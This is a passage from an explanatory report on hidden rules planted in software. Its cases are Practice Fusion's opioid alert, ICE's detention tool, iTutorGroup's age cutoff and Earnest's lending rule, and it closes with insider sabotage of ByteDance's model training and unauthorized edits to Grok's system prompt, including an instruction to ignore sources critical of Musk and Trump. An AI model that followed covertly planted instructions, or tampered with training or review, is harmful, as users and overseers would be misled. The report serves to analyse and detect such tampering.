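Prosecutors estimated that the alerts led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions for extended-release opioids, based on the higher prescribing rate among providers who received the alerts. That comparison could overstate the effect, because a doctor who treats many people in pain will see more alerts and write more opioid prescriptions anyway. Purdue's emails mention a test group and a control group, which would help if the two groups were alike, but the charges do not describe how they were chosen.

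Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be only one for every 2,300 alerts, or about one per provider over almost three years. No doctor could have noticed such a small change in their own prescribing. Practice Fusion and Purdue could see it because they had data from the whole network. In December 2016, Practice Fusion reported to Purdue "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The same presentation showed that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the worst result of the treatments compared. Those patients may have been harder to treat, but the figures gave neither company a medical reason to want more of these prescriptions.

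The companies gave a different impression in public, reporting on a symposium poster that opioids' share of treatment plans had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 percent. Laine and Doctor (2020) write that the alert led doctors to start more than 700,000 pain plans between 2016 and 2017, and that 20 to 33 percent of these, or at least 140,000, involved opioids. If the number of plans grows, opioid prescribing can rise even as opioids' share of plans falls. The poster left out actual prescriptions, which would have shown whether this happened, and did not mention that marketing budgets had paid for the alert.

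### Why testing the software would have found no fault

A tester who created an imaginary patient with two recent pain scores of 3, then raised both to 4, would have seen the treatment-plan alert only in the second case, as the design required. Reading the code would have revealed the same threshold and ten options, and re-running an old visit would have produced the same alert.

A software test checks whether a program behaves as its written specification requires. Wisconsin's examiners could show that something was wrong with the lottery machines because the installed file differed from the one submitted for checking. Practice Fusion's program matched its approved design, so a software test would not have exposed the corruption, which lay in how the two companies had arrived at that design.

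A reviewer could instead have compared the alert with an outside standard, such as the CDC guideline. The guideline was public and the alert's menu was on every user's screen, so any doctor who compared them could have seen that they disagreed. But the disagreement had plausible innocent explanations. The designers might have been careless, or might have finished most of their work before the guideline came out. The menu also didn't recommend any particular treatment, and a doctor could always choose physical therapy. Investigators needed the contract and the emails to establish that somebody had designed the alert to sell opioids.

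### An inquiry that began with a missing brain scan

An unrelated death led prosecutors to the scheme. According to Seven Days, Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor for not ordering a scan. Her electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one, but nobody had carried it out. Owen Foster, the federal lawyer defending the clinic, suspected that the clinic's records software, made by eClinicalWorks, was at fault. His office investigated and obtained a $155 million settlement in May 2017.

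The investigators then used what they had learned to look for similar problems at other companies. They first demanded documents from Practice Fusion in March 2017, according to *Allscripts' Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. The criminal charges over the opioid alert grew out of this civil fraud inquiry. Prosecutors acknowledged that they might not have discovered the scheme without the Monachelli lawsuit. Published accounts do not identify which document first revealed the scheme, and they mention no tip from an employee or complaint from a doctor about the alert.

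The alert had been live for eight months when prosecutors made their first demand for information, and it kept running for about two more years, until around April 2019. If alerts appeared at a steady rate, some 175 million of the 230 million came after that demand.

The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that Practice Fusion repeatedly said it had found nothing troubling, and did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors asked for documents about Purdue. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company in writing that it was not cooperating, and soon afterwards they moved part of the inquiry undercover. The company removed the alerts that drug companies had paid for only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

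Steven Mack, who had been director of national accounts in 2015 and 2016, deleted hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop. He later admitted trying to obstruct the investigation, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $20,000 fine, according to HHS OIG's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

It is uncertain how long the rule survived undetected because the public record does not show when prosecutors learned what the alert was for. They must have known by spring 2019, so it went undetected for at most about two years and nine months. It is also unclear how long they let the alert run once they understood it. Ordering its removal would have revealed to the company what they had found. Doctors and patients learned of the scheme on 27 January 2020, three and a half years after the alert launched and about nine months after it stopped.

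### What certification covered

Practice Fusion's software was federally certified throughout. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary program in which approved bodies check that records software has certain functions. Doctors needed certified software to claim federal incentive payments.

Checking that software can perform a function does not show who chose an alert's contents, or why. The certifiers also relied on what the company told them. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the government's allegation that Practice Fusion hid from its certifier that several versions of its software could not export patients' records in a standard form. After certification, the company allegedly disabled access to the export feature. If the certifier missed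 a lack of basic functions, it was unlikely to find a secret marketing deal. Tokyo Medical University's accreditors had similarly missed a rule that the university left out of its self-evaluation.

Certification did indirectly help expose the alert. Prosecutors demanded the company's documents because they suspected false claims about its certification, and those documents led them to the alert.

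### The $145 million settlement

Practice Fusion agreed to pay a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeit the $959,700 it had received from Purdue, and pay $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The total was more than the $100 million that Allscripts, another health software company, had paid for Practice Fusion in 2018. The civil settlement also covered the certification claims and thirteen other sponsored alerts, so its size does not measure the harm done by the opioid alert. The company did not admit liability for those other claims.

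Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges against Practice Fusion after three years if the company kept to the terms of the agreement. An independent oversight organisation had to approve any new sponsored alert before doctors saw it. This added a check on the alert's design, which ordinary software testing would not have questioned. The US Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) also required the company to keep every version of its code used for certification, so that investigators would not face the problem that arose in Iowa, where the lottery's machines had been wiped.

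The oversight organisation resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied it adequate access to information and witnesses and had failed to replace it. The company denied breaking the agreement, but in March 2022 it accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension, according to the US Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

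### Telling users who wrote and funded a rule

For a time, US rules moved towards more disclosure. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis. These facts include who built the tool, who paid for it and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

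ONC is now withdrawing that requirement. It proposed the change as part of a wider plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, described in Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, issued in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still ends the duty to provide the 31 facts, effective 28 December 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the same disclosures in their contracts.

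The 31 facts would not have covered the pain alert, because it reacted to recorded scores and did not make predictions. According to Healthcare Dive, the rule that introduced the 31 facts also set disclosure requirements for other clinical decision support. It is unclear from accounts of the 2026 rule what developers must still disclose about simple alerts.

If Practice Fusion had been required to name the alert's funder, it would have had to either show doctors an opioid maker's name beside a menu that included opioids or make a false statement. Its contract identified Purdue and could have disproved that statement. Seeing Purdue's name would have given doctors a reason to compare the menu with the CDC guideline. The name alone would not have proved wrongdoing, since Merck's sponsorship of a vaccine alert was legal.

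## Two screening rules exposed by their results: US immigration detention and iTutorGroup

Prosecutors discovered Practice Fusion's opioid deal by reading the company's documents. Outsiders rarely have that access, but they can sometimes infer a rule from the decisions it produces. Lawyers inferred one from about 20,000 decisions by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose software had stopped recommending that anyone be released. A job applicant inferred another from two decisions by iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, after reapplying with a different date of birth.

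### The tool that stopped recommending release

ICE arrests people it believes the United States can deport. Many of them are eligible to go free while their cases continue, and an officer has to judge whether each one is dangerous or likely to miss a hearing. Since 2013, officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide. They enter facts such as a person's criminal record and family ties, and the program rates both risks and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor can override.

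According to the legal complaint reproduced in The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020), the program could originally recommend release, release on bond (a deposit against failing to appear) or detention, or leave the choice to a supervisor.

ICE removed the first two options at different times. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish 2020), a law review article based on internal documents, dates the end of bond recommendations to February 2015, under President Obama. The same update replaced most of the usual signs of flight risk, including a history of absconding, with the government's enforcement priorities. Entering the country unlawfully after 1 January 2014 now scored 14 points, and nine points made someone a high flight risk. The program still recommended release for people it rated low on both risks.

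That ended in June 2017. NYCLU's *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), a brief by the New York Civil Liberties Union, traces the decision through documents the government handed over. In January 2017 President Trump signed an executive order calling for tougher enforcement. In February the Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, wrote that the order should inform detention decisions, and ICE told staff in a memorandum to grant release "sparingly". On 6 June ICE emailed its field offices that the program had changed and that its recommendations would now comply with the president's orders. It is unclear which official approved the change to the software.

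ICE therefore told its own staff about the change but not the people it detained. Evans and Koulish write that ICE also withheld the program's results from detainees' lawyers and from the immigration judges who review detention. Because the rule was hidden only from outsiders, and the agency confirmed it when reporters asked, it is a less clear-cut example of a planted rule than Volkswagen's. Still, anyone who took the recommendation as a measure of risk would have been misled.

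The June 2017 update contained a second change, which the lawyers found only during the court case. Before the update, people who had entered unlawfully before 2014 scored no points for it, and those with an unknown entry date scored one. The new scoring table appeared to give both groups 14 points. In the version Evans and Koulish describe, family and community ties could subtract at most six points, so nobody who started with 14 could be rated a low flight risk.

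| Change | Took effect | Earliest known public account | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more bond recommendations | February 2015 | Complaint, February 2020 | 5 years |
| No more release recommendations | June 2017 | Reuters, June 2018 | 1 year |
| 14 points for more kinds of unlawful entry | June 2017 | NYCLU brief, December 2020 | 3½ years |

The same update removed the release option and changed the points, but the change to the points stayed out of public view more than three times as long. A missing option is easy to describe to a reporter, while noticing the new points requires comparing two versions of a scoring table.

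### What Reuters reported and how ICE explained it

Reuters revealed on 20 June 2018 that the program no longer had a release option. A records request by the BuzzFeed reporter Singer-Vine (2018) quotes a passage in which an ICE spokesman, Matthew Bourke, confirmed the change but noted that staff could override the program. It is unclear whether the Reuters reporters first noticed a pattern in the detention figures or heard about the change from someone.

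NYCLU recounts that Reuters also found ICE had detained more than 43,000 people with no criminal history in 2017, three times as many as in 2016. The software change cannot explain the whole increase, because ICE made it nearly halfway through the year and was also arresting more people without convictions. In the New York area, their share of arrests rose from 13 percent in 2016 to 36 percent in 2019, according to the complaint.

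The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, presented the change as ordinary policy. It said it had "removed the system recommendation of 'release'" to align the program with an executive order on border security, according to Defense One (2018). ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* explains that the order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people until their hearings.

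VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that ICE also said the program could still make bond recommendations. But the documents that Evans and Koulish obtained show that these had ended three years earlier, which the spokesman may not have known.

### Getting the records

In 2011, while ICE was still testing the program in two offices, Koulish and a colleague began requesting records about it under the US Freedom of Information Act. In autumn 2014 a larger group sent five more requests. The department replied that it had no records describing how the program calculated risk, although it had already described the program to Congress and the press.

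The group sued with free help from a law firm, and both sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office. It took the researchers more than six years to get the scoring tables, emails about changes to them and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. The scoring rules they describe in detail end in October 2016, so their work did not uncover the removal of the release option, and their article cites Reuters for it.

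NYCLU made its own request for the data in July 2018, a month after the Reuters story. ICE denied it, and NYCLU sued to get the data, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The records covered decisions by ICE's New York office from January 2013 to September 2019. On 28 February 2020, NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, used the records to bring a class action. In August 2018, Singer-Vine had requested documents about the software change, and his request also led to a lawsuit.

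In this case, records requests worked better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. NYCLU knew from Reuters what had changed and roughly when, so it could request data that would show the effect.

### Release rates before and after

*Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) gives the New York figures. Hellerstein was the federal judge in the case, and David Hausman, a doctoral student in political science at Stanford, had analysed the data for the plaintiffs. The last column here adds releases and bonds together.

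| Group | Period | Cases | Released | Bond set | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 13,532 | 2,227 | 1,719 | 29.2% |
| Everyone | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 6,901 | 109 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Low risk | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 874 | 348 | 61 | 46.8% |
| Low risk | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 9 | 3 | 3.7% |

The opinion gives 6,788 as the number of cases for one of the later figures, but this is probably the number of people detained, since it equals 6,901 minus the 113 whom ICE released or offered bond. According to the complaint, the rate for low-risk people fell from 47 to 3 percent, but only the first figure includes bonds. With bonds included in both, the rate fell from 47 to 4 percent.

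The low-risk rows are the most informative because they rely on ICE's own ratings. If the office had merely begun arresting more dangerous people, overall releases would have fallen, but the release rate among people the program still rated low-risk should have stayed about the same. That rate fell by 43 percentage points, or about 14 standard errors. At Tokyo Medical University, by contrast, women had the higher pass rate in some years when the rule was in force.

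The new scoring makes the drop in releases harder to justify. It appears to have made a low-risk rating more difficult to get, and the share of cases rated low risk fell from 6.5 to 4.7 percent. The 322 people who still qualified had met a stricter standard than the earlier 874, yet ICE detained nearly all of them.

Immigration judges in New York also disagreed with ICE. According to the complaint, they granted bond to about 40 percent of the detained people who got a bond hearing, while ICE released almost no one. The judges may have seen evidence that ICE had not, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. People waited between several weeks and nearly three months for a first hearing.

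William Joyce, deputy director of the New York office, denied that it had a policy of refusing release. He told the court that officers considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 were of people with a criminal conviction or pending charges. He also cited a national rise in people missing their hearings after release. Hellerstein pointed out that none of this explained a sudden change in 2017, because the government had not shown that its earlier arrests were any different. He wrote that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

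The data do not show how much of the fall in releases came from the software and how much from the policy around it. About 40 percent of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 got release or bond, well above the average for the whole period before June 2017, so the rate had started falling before ICE removed the release option. Supervisors could still override the program, but the complaint says that after the change they departed from a recommendation to detain in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The same instruction from higher officials probably shaped both the program and the supervisors' decisions.

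### The tool after its exposure

At the end of March 2020, Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop using any practice stricter than those in force before 6 June 2017. In November an ICE official testified that the office was still using the altered program and considering its recommendations. She knew of no attempt to identify which practices had become stricter. The office had added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons.

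The two sides settled in March 2022. The agreement gave everyone arrested by the New York office the right to a fair assessment for release, according to PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice* (2022). Three years later the same lawyers returned to court, alleging that ICE had broken the agreement. They said the office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Most of that period fell under President Biden, so if the figures are right, the practice outlasted the administration that introduced it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

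### One applicant, two birth dates

iTutorGroup, based in China, hired thousands of tutors a year in the United States to teach English online from their homes. Its application form asked for a date of birth. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work, alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

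According to HR Dive, one woman applied with her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

The EEOC sued in May 2022, alleging that the company had rejected more than 200 older applicants this way (EEOC 2022). The alleged rejections took place between late March and early April 2020, according to JD Supra. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, or about $1,800 each if split equally among 200 people. It denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court ruled on them.

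Insurance Journal (2023) called this the EEOC's first lawsuit over a company's use of artificial intelligence in employment decisions. But the law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a form that asked for a date of birth and software that rejected people above a certain age. A programmer could write such a rule in a line or two of code. If the EEOC was right, the rule was clearly deliberate, since cut-offs of exactly 55 for women and 60 for men are unlikely to arise by accident.

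iTutorGroup had stopped hiring in the United States by the time it settled. If it starts again, it may not ask for a date of birth before offering someone a job, and Lichtenstein (2025) notes that this order was still in force in August 2025. The order removes the information the rule needed, which is easier to check than a promise not to misuse it.

It is unknown how long the rule survived. The applicant had good reason to suspect it within a day of her rejection, but the public learned of it about two years later. It is unclear when the company set up the rule or when she contacted the EEOC.

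### How many pairs a test needs

One pair of applications was enough for the iTutorGroup applicant because the alleged rule was absolute. Her real birth date put her over the age limit, the new one put her under it, and she was otherwise qualified enough for an interview. If she had lacked the qualifications, or had changed her age from 70 to 62, both over the limit, the company would have rejected both applications and she would have learned nothing.

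Most rules change only some outcomes. A small penalty, for instance, changes the result only for people near the pass mark. If changing an attribute alters the outcome in a share d of cases, a randomly chosen pair fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − d. All n independent pairs fail to reveal it with probability (1 − d)^n, so at least one reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n.

| Share of outcomes that change (d) | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a change |
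|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When d is small, the number of pairs is roughly 3 divided by d. If d is 3 percent, a tester who stops after ten pairs has only a 26 percent chance of seeing any difference, so ten matching results are weak evidence that a system is fair.

A tester is more likely to detect a penalty by choosing cases near the pass mark, where even a small one changes the decision. Seeing the score helps even more, because it reveals a penalty whether or not the decision changes. Joe Collier could see the scores on the screen at St George's, so he needed only one pair.

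The formula also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same application, which human reviewers and some AI models do not. Suppose identical applications get different answers in 10 percent of pairs, half in each direction, and a hidden rule causes the older applicant to lose in another 3 percent. In 99 pairs, a tester should expect about eight results that favour the younger version and five that favour the older one, which could easily be luck. The tester would need about 1,100 pairs for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

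The iTutorGroup applicant could not rule out chance either. The company might have had more vacancies the next day, or a different person might have read her form. A third application with her real date of birth would have tested this, because another immediate rejection would have been hard to attribute to timing. The speed of the first rejection already suggested software, and the EEOC alleged about 200 other rejections, which make chance a poor explanation. Even if only one in 20 of those applicants would normally have been offered an interview, the chance of all 200 being rejected would be about 1 in 28,500.

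No number of pairs will expose a narrow rule if the tester never meets its trigger.

### Bulk records or test cases

To expose the rule, the applicant had to suspect that her age was the reason for her rejection, submit a second application with a false date of birth through an open online form, and wait a day. She did not need a lawyer, a legal right to data or any knowledge of how the software worked. Giving a false date of birth is harder where an organisation checks identity documents, and riskier on a loan application, because lying on one can be a crime in the United States.

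Nobody detained by ICE could have run such a test, because an officer enters the facts after an arrest and the person cannot ask to go through the process again with a different history. An insider running paired tests might also have missed the removal of the release option, because it affected everybody. Changing a person's nationality, age or criminal record would never have produced a recommendation to release, so the insider might have concluded that the program treated people alike. It would have worked better to take someone whom the program recommended releasing in 2016 and enter the same facts after June 2017, because the recommendation would have been different.

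Bulk records can reveal a rule that applies to everyone if they begin before the rule did. The New York data went back far enough and included the risk ratings. Without those ratings, ICE could have attributed the drop to arrests of more dangerous people. The main obstacle was getting the records. NYCLU filed its class action 19 months after its request, even though it knew what to look for. The Freedom of Information Act also covers only federal agencies, so the tutoring applicant could not have used it to demand iTutorGroup's hiring records. Getting such records from a private company usually takes a regulator or a lawsuit.

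### A lender's automatic refusals

In 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office documented a similar cut-off in lending. Earnest, a student loan company, automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the permit for permanent residence in the United States. The rule applied at the first stage of screening, before applicants had submitted a full application or anyone had considered whether they could repay. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, states that the rule ran until 30 June 2023. It does not give a start date, though Earnest began lending in 2014.

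The rule was deliberate but may not have been secret. Earnest could have told applicants about the requirement, and the settlement contains no allegation that it hid this specific rule. The Attorney General did allege that the company gave some rejected applicants wrong reasons. Employees had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu that left out several factors the scoring models used, such as the ranking of an applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, they picked another.

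A paired test is much harder to design when the rejection letter gives the wrong reason. An applicant who trusts the letter will change the attribute it mentions, be rejected again and give up. The tutoring applicant was not misled in this way.

The Attorney General also objected to a score based on the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which Earnest used in refinancing decisions until September 2017. The score was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. People at Earnest chose it because they thought it would predict default, and there is no sign that they meant it to exclude anyone by race. The green card rule, by contrast, excluded exactly the people it named. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects, which would have made it hard for the company to notice either problem from its results.

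Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and denied breaking the law. It also has to test its lending models for fairness every year, list the dates each one was in use, and keep records of its automated decisions for four years. An investigator could use those records to compare approval rates before and after a change, as Hausman did with ICE's records.

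## Insider changes at two AI companies: ByteDance and xAI

In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with programs his colleagues were using to train AI models. ByteDance's engineers could read their own code and logs, yet by the company's account the interference lasted into a second month. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice admitted that someone had changed the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok, without permission. People with no access to xAI's systems noticed one of the changes the same day.

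The ByteDance case does not fit the definition of a planted rule well, because most of the alleged interference stopped models from training properly rather than planting a chosen behaviour in them, as data poisoning does. The case is included because the cause was hidden from the people who relied on the results.

### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

On 19 October 2024, ByteDance responded to rumours that had spread on Chinese social media. The company had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. According to the rumours, he had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and caused losses of over $10 million. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Intern Dismissed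 by ByteDance Raises Nearly $30 Million* (2026). It also said the interference had not affected its official projects or other business, TechNode (2024) reported.

On 5 November the company gave its staff more detail in a notice that Ifeng quoted in July 2026. According to the notice, a former intern surnamed Tian wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. ByteDance also reported him to his university and two business groups that combat fraud.

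The intern was Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University who had worked at ByteDance since 2021. He admits interfering with a colleague's programs but disputes the scale and the motive.

### Ten days, two months or five

Tian gave his first full account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said a new intern had been taking other people's computing time and stopping their programs, and that the team leader had not resolved the resulting complaints. Tian had ChatGPT write a program to stall or stop that intern's jobs. He called this "simple justice", though he accepted that it was wrong.

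Less than 13 hours later, a long statement backed by five named former colleagues appeared online, according to Huxiu's *Tian Keyu Takes an Oath* (2026). They described a much longer campaign against the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. TMTPost's *Questions over Tian Keyu's "Poisoning"* (2026) compared their statement with the other two accounts.

| | Tian | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues |
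|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in about ten days | June to July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Target | One intern's programs | A research project's training runs | LlamaGen, then Goku |
| Method | A program that stopped or stalled jobs | Writing and altering code | Altering shared training software and part of a model |
| Motive | To stop an intern who was bullying others | Anger over how the team shared resources | A shortage of GPUs for his own project |

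Tian's account has changed. Huxiu describes a screenshot from October 2024 in which he said somebody else had altered the code and blamed him. People inside ByteDance also told reporters that he had accused another intern. In the podcast, he denied ever blaming anyone else.

The colleagues have a grievance and published their statement more than two years after the events. But Ifeng's *Tian Keyu, the Intern ByteDance Fired, Has a Start-up Valued at $200 Million* (2026) checked the profiles of three signatories. All three had been interns at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors of the Goku paper, so they were well placed to know what had happened.

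ByteDance's figure of two months is the best supported, because the company investigated at the time and issued its notice three months after the discovery. The earlier sabotage, from March to May, is still only alleged. The colleagues also describe more damage than ByteDance has acknowledged. They say Goku was important enough that the company assigned a specialist infrastructure team to keep its training stable.

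### How the team found the altered code

According to the colleagues, Goku's training became so unreliable that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening. They trusted one another, so they opened the discussion to everyone involved. They allege that Tian was in the group chat and attended the meetings, then adjusted his code to stay ahead of their search.

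On 30 July 2024 a team member investigating a fault found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used the machine. Tian told his manager that he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not investigate further that day. The next day another colleague found files in Tian's directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. The team spent the day matching them to the failures of the previous months.

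The altered code involved the random seed that determines how a training program shuffles its examples. Engineers normally fix the seed so that they can repeat a run with the examples in the same order. The colleagues say the altered version used a new seed every time. The change at ByteDance prevented engineers from replaying a failed run exactly, whereas examiners could replay Eddie Tipton's lottery draws because his seeds were predictable.

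### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Large training runs often fail without any interference. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to a Meta paper cited by Huxiu. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 1,000 GPUs would stop about every 51 hours.

Goku began with roughly as many GPUs as Tian's own project, which used over a thousand. The colleagues recall that its training stopped every day or two at first. Meta's figures would predict a similar rate without sabotage, although the two companies' equipment and software differed. Later, Goku could barely run for two or three hours. This was far worse than Meta's figures would suggest for 1,000 GPUs, but the project was also receiving more GPUs by then, and new software tends to have more faults.

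A moderate increase in failures is hard to spot. Suppose a run normally stops 3.5 times a week and a saboteur doubles that to seven. Even without sabotage, about one week in 15 would have seven or more stops, so a single bad week proves little. Several in a row would show that something had changed, but the cause could be a failing chip, a corrupted data file or a recent software update. Engineers reasonably check those first because they are much more common than sabotage.

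Occasional faults also make useless repairs look successful. After a repair that did nothing, a training run that stops every two days on average still has about a 14 percent chance of lasting four days without a stop. Ifeng reports that when Goku's training recovered after a change, the team struggled to tell whether they had fixed the problem.

Sabotage can also make a model perform poorly without causing a crash. The colleagues allege that in March 2024 Tian added random noise to a ready-made component that LlamaGen relied on. LlamaGen trained badly until its developer downloaded a fresh copy of the component. Nobody suspected tampering. Researchers are used to ideas that don't work and may abandon a weak project without finding out why it failed.

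The developer had both copies, and comparing their checksums would have shown that they differed. Regularly checking the installed PyTorch files against an approved copy could also have found the alteration, whether or not training was failing. The approved copy would have had to be somewhere an intern could not change it.

### The lawsuit

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing in November 2024 for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) noted that it was unusual for a company to sue an intern, especially for so much. The damages sought were about a tenth of the rumoured loss. People inside ByteDance told reporters that the company had first left the matter to his university, but sued because he kept denying responsibility.

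The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology. According to Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, he also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years' wages plus the company's legal costs, so the two penalties may overlap. He called the ruling fair. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026. It is unclear whether the court determined how long the interference had lasted.

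### An image generator that added a word

The former colleagues' second allegation describes something closer to a planted rule. In 2024 Tian was leading the development of a model that generated images from written descriptions, and he gave his team a version to try. The colleagues say they discovered after his dismissal that it was PixArt, an existing model that anyone could download. They also say that the software secretly added the word "City" to every description before passing it to the model.

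They believe the extra word was meant to keep anyone from noticing that PixArt produced nearly the same picture from the same description. The testers had wondered why the outlines of city buildings kept appearing in the background. The engineer who installed the program could not see why, because he had received the program in a form that hid its code. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when Ifeng published its report.

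### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A company can similarly steer a chatbot through its system prompt, the instructions the company places ahead of every conversation. Anyone who can edit this prompt can change the chatbot's answers for every user almost immediately, without retraining the model. But the prompt is written in ordinary language, so anyone who sees it can understand it.

In February 2025 users of X, Musk's social network, discovered that Grok's prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots by a user who goes by Wyatt Walls. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. eWeek reports that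 he said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. He also said that code reviewers had missed it and that Musk was not involved.

The second change had more obvious effects. In May, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok answered the question and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

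xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

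| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change made | Date not published | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time |
| Users noticed | By 23 February | 14 May |
| Change reversed | By 23 February | By 15 May |
| Company's explanation | An employee acted without asking, and reviewers missed it | Someone bypassed the review |

The February dates come from updates by The Decoder (2025). The May change lasted less than two days, while the February one could have been in place for much longer before anyone saw it. xAI is the only source for the claim that nobody in charge had approved either change.

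An answer from Grok soon after the May change also cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not at first say whether the answer was connected to the change, according to The Decoder, but it later blamed the same unauthorized change. Outsiders could not confirm this from the answer alone, because a strange chatbot answer, like a failed training run, can have several causes.

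### Why Grok's users were quicker

Users could easily tell that something was wrong when they asked Grok about a baseball player and it replied about South African farmers. They could post the replies, and other people could question Grok themselves within minutes. At ByteDance, only colleagues saw the failures, and a crashed training run looked much the same whatever had caused it.

Whoever made the May change might have hidden it for longer by restricting it to questions about South Africa. Users could then have attributed a slanted answer on a political question to the model's training. The February instruction was similarly narrow. It affected only answers that might draw on sources critical of Musk or Trump, and a reader would struggle to notice that such a source was missing. Users exposed that change by reading the instruction itself, because xAI had left the prompt open to them. A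 chatbot can invent text when asked for its instructions, so Babuschkin's confirmation was stronger evidence than any screenshot.

People may not find a hidden change even when they can question the model. If the colleagues' allegation about the image generator is true, ByteDance's staff used it every day and saw the stray buildings without guessing the reason. Unlike Grok's users, they could not read the model's instructions.

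### The controls xAI promised

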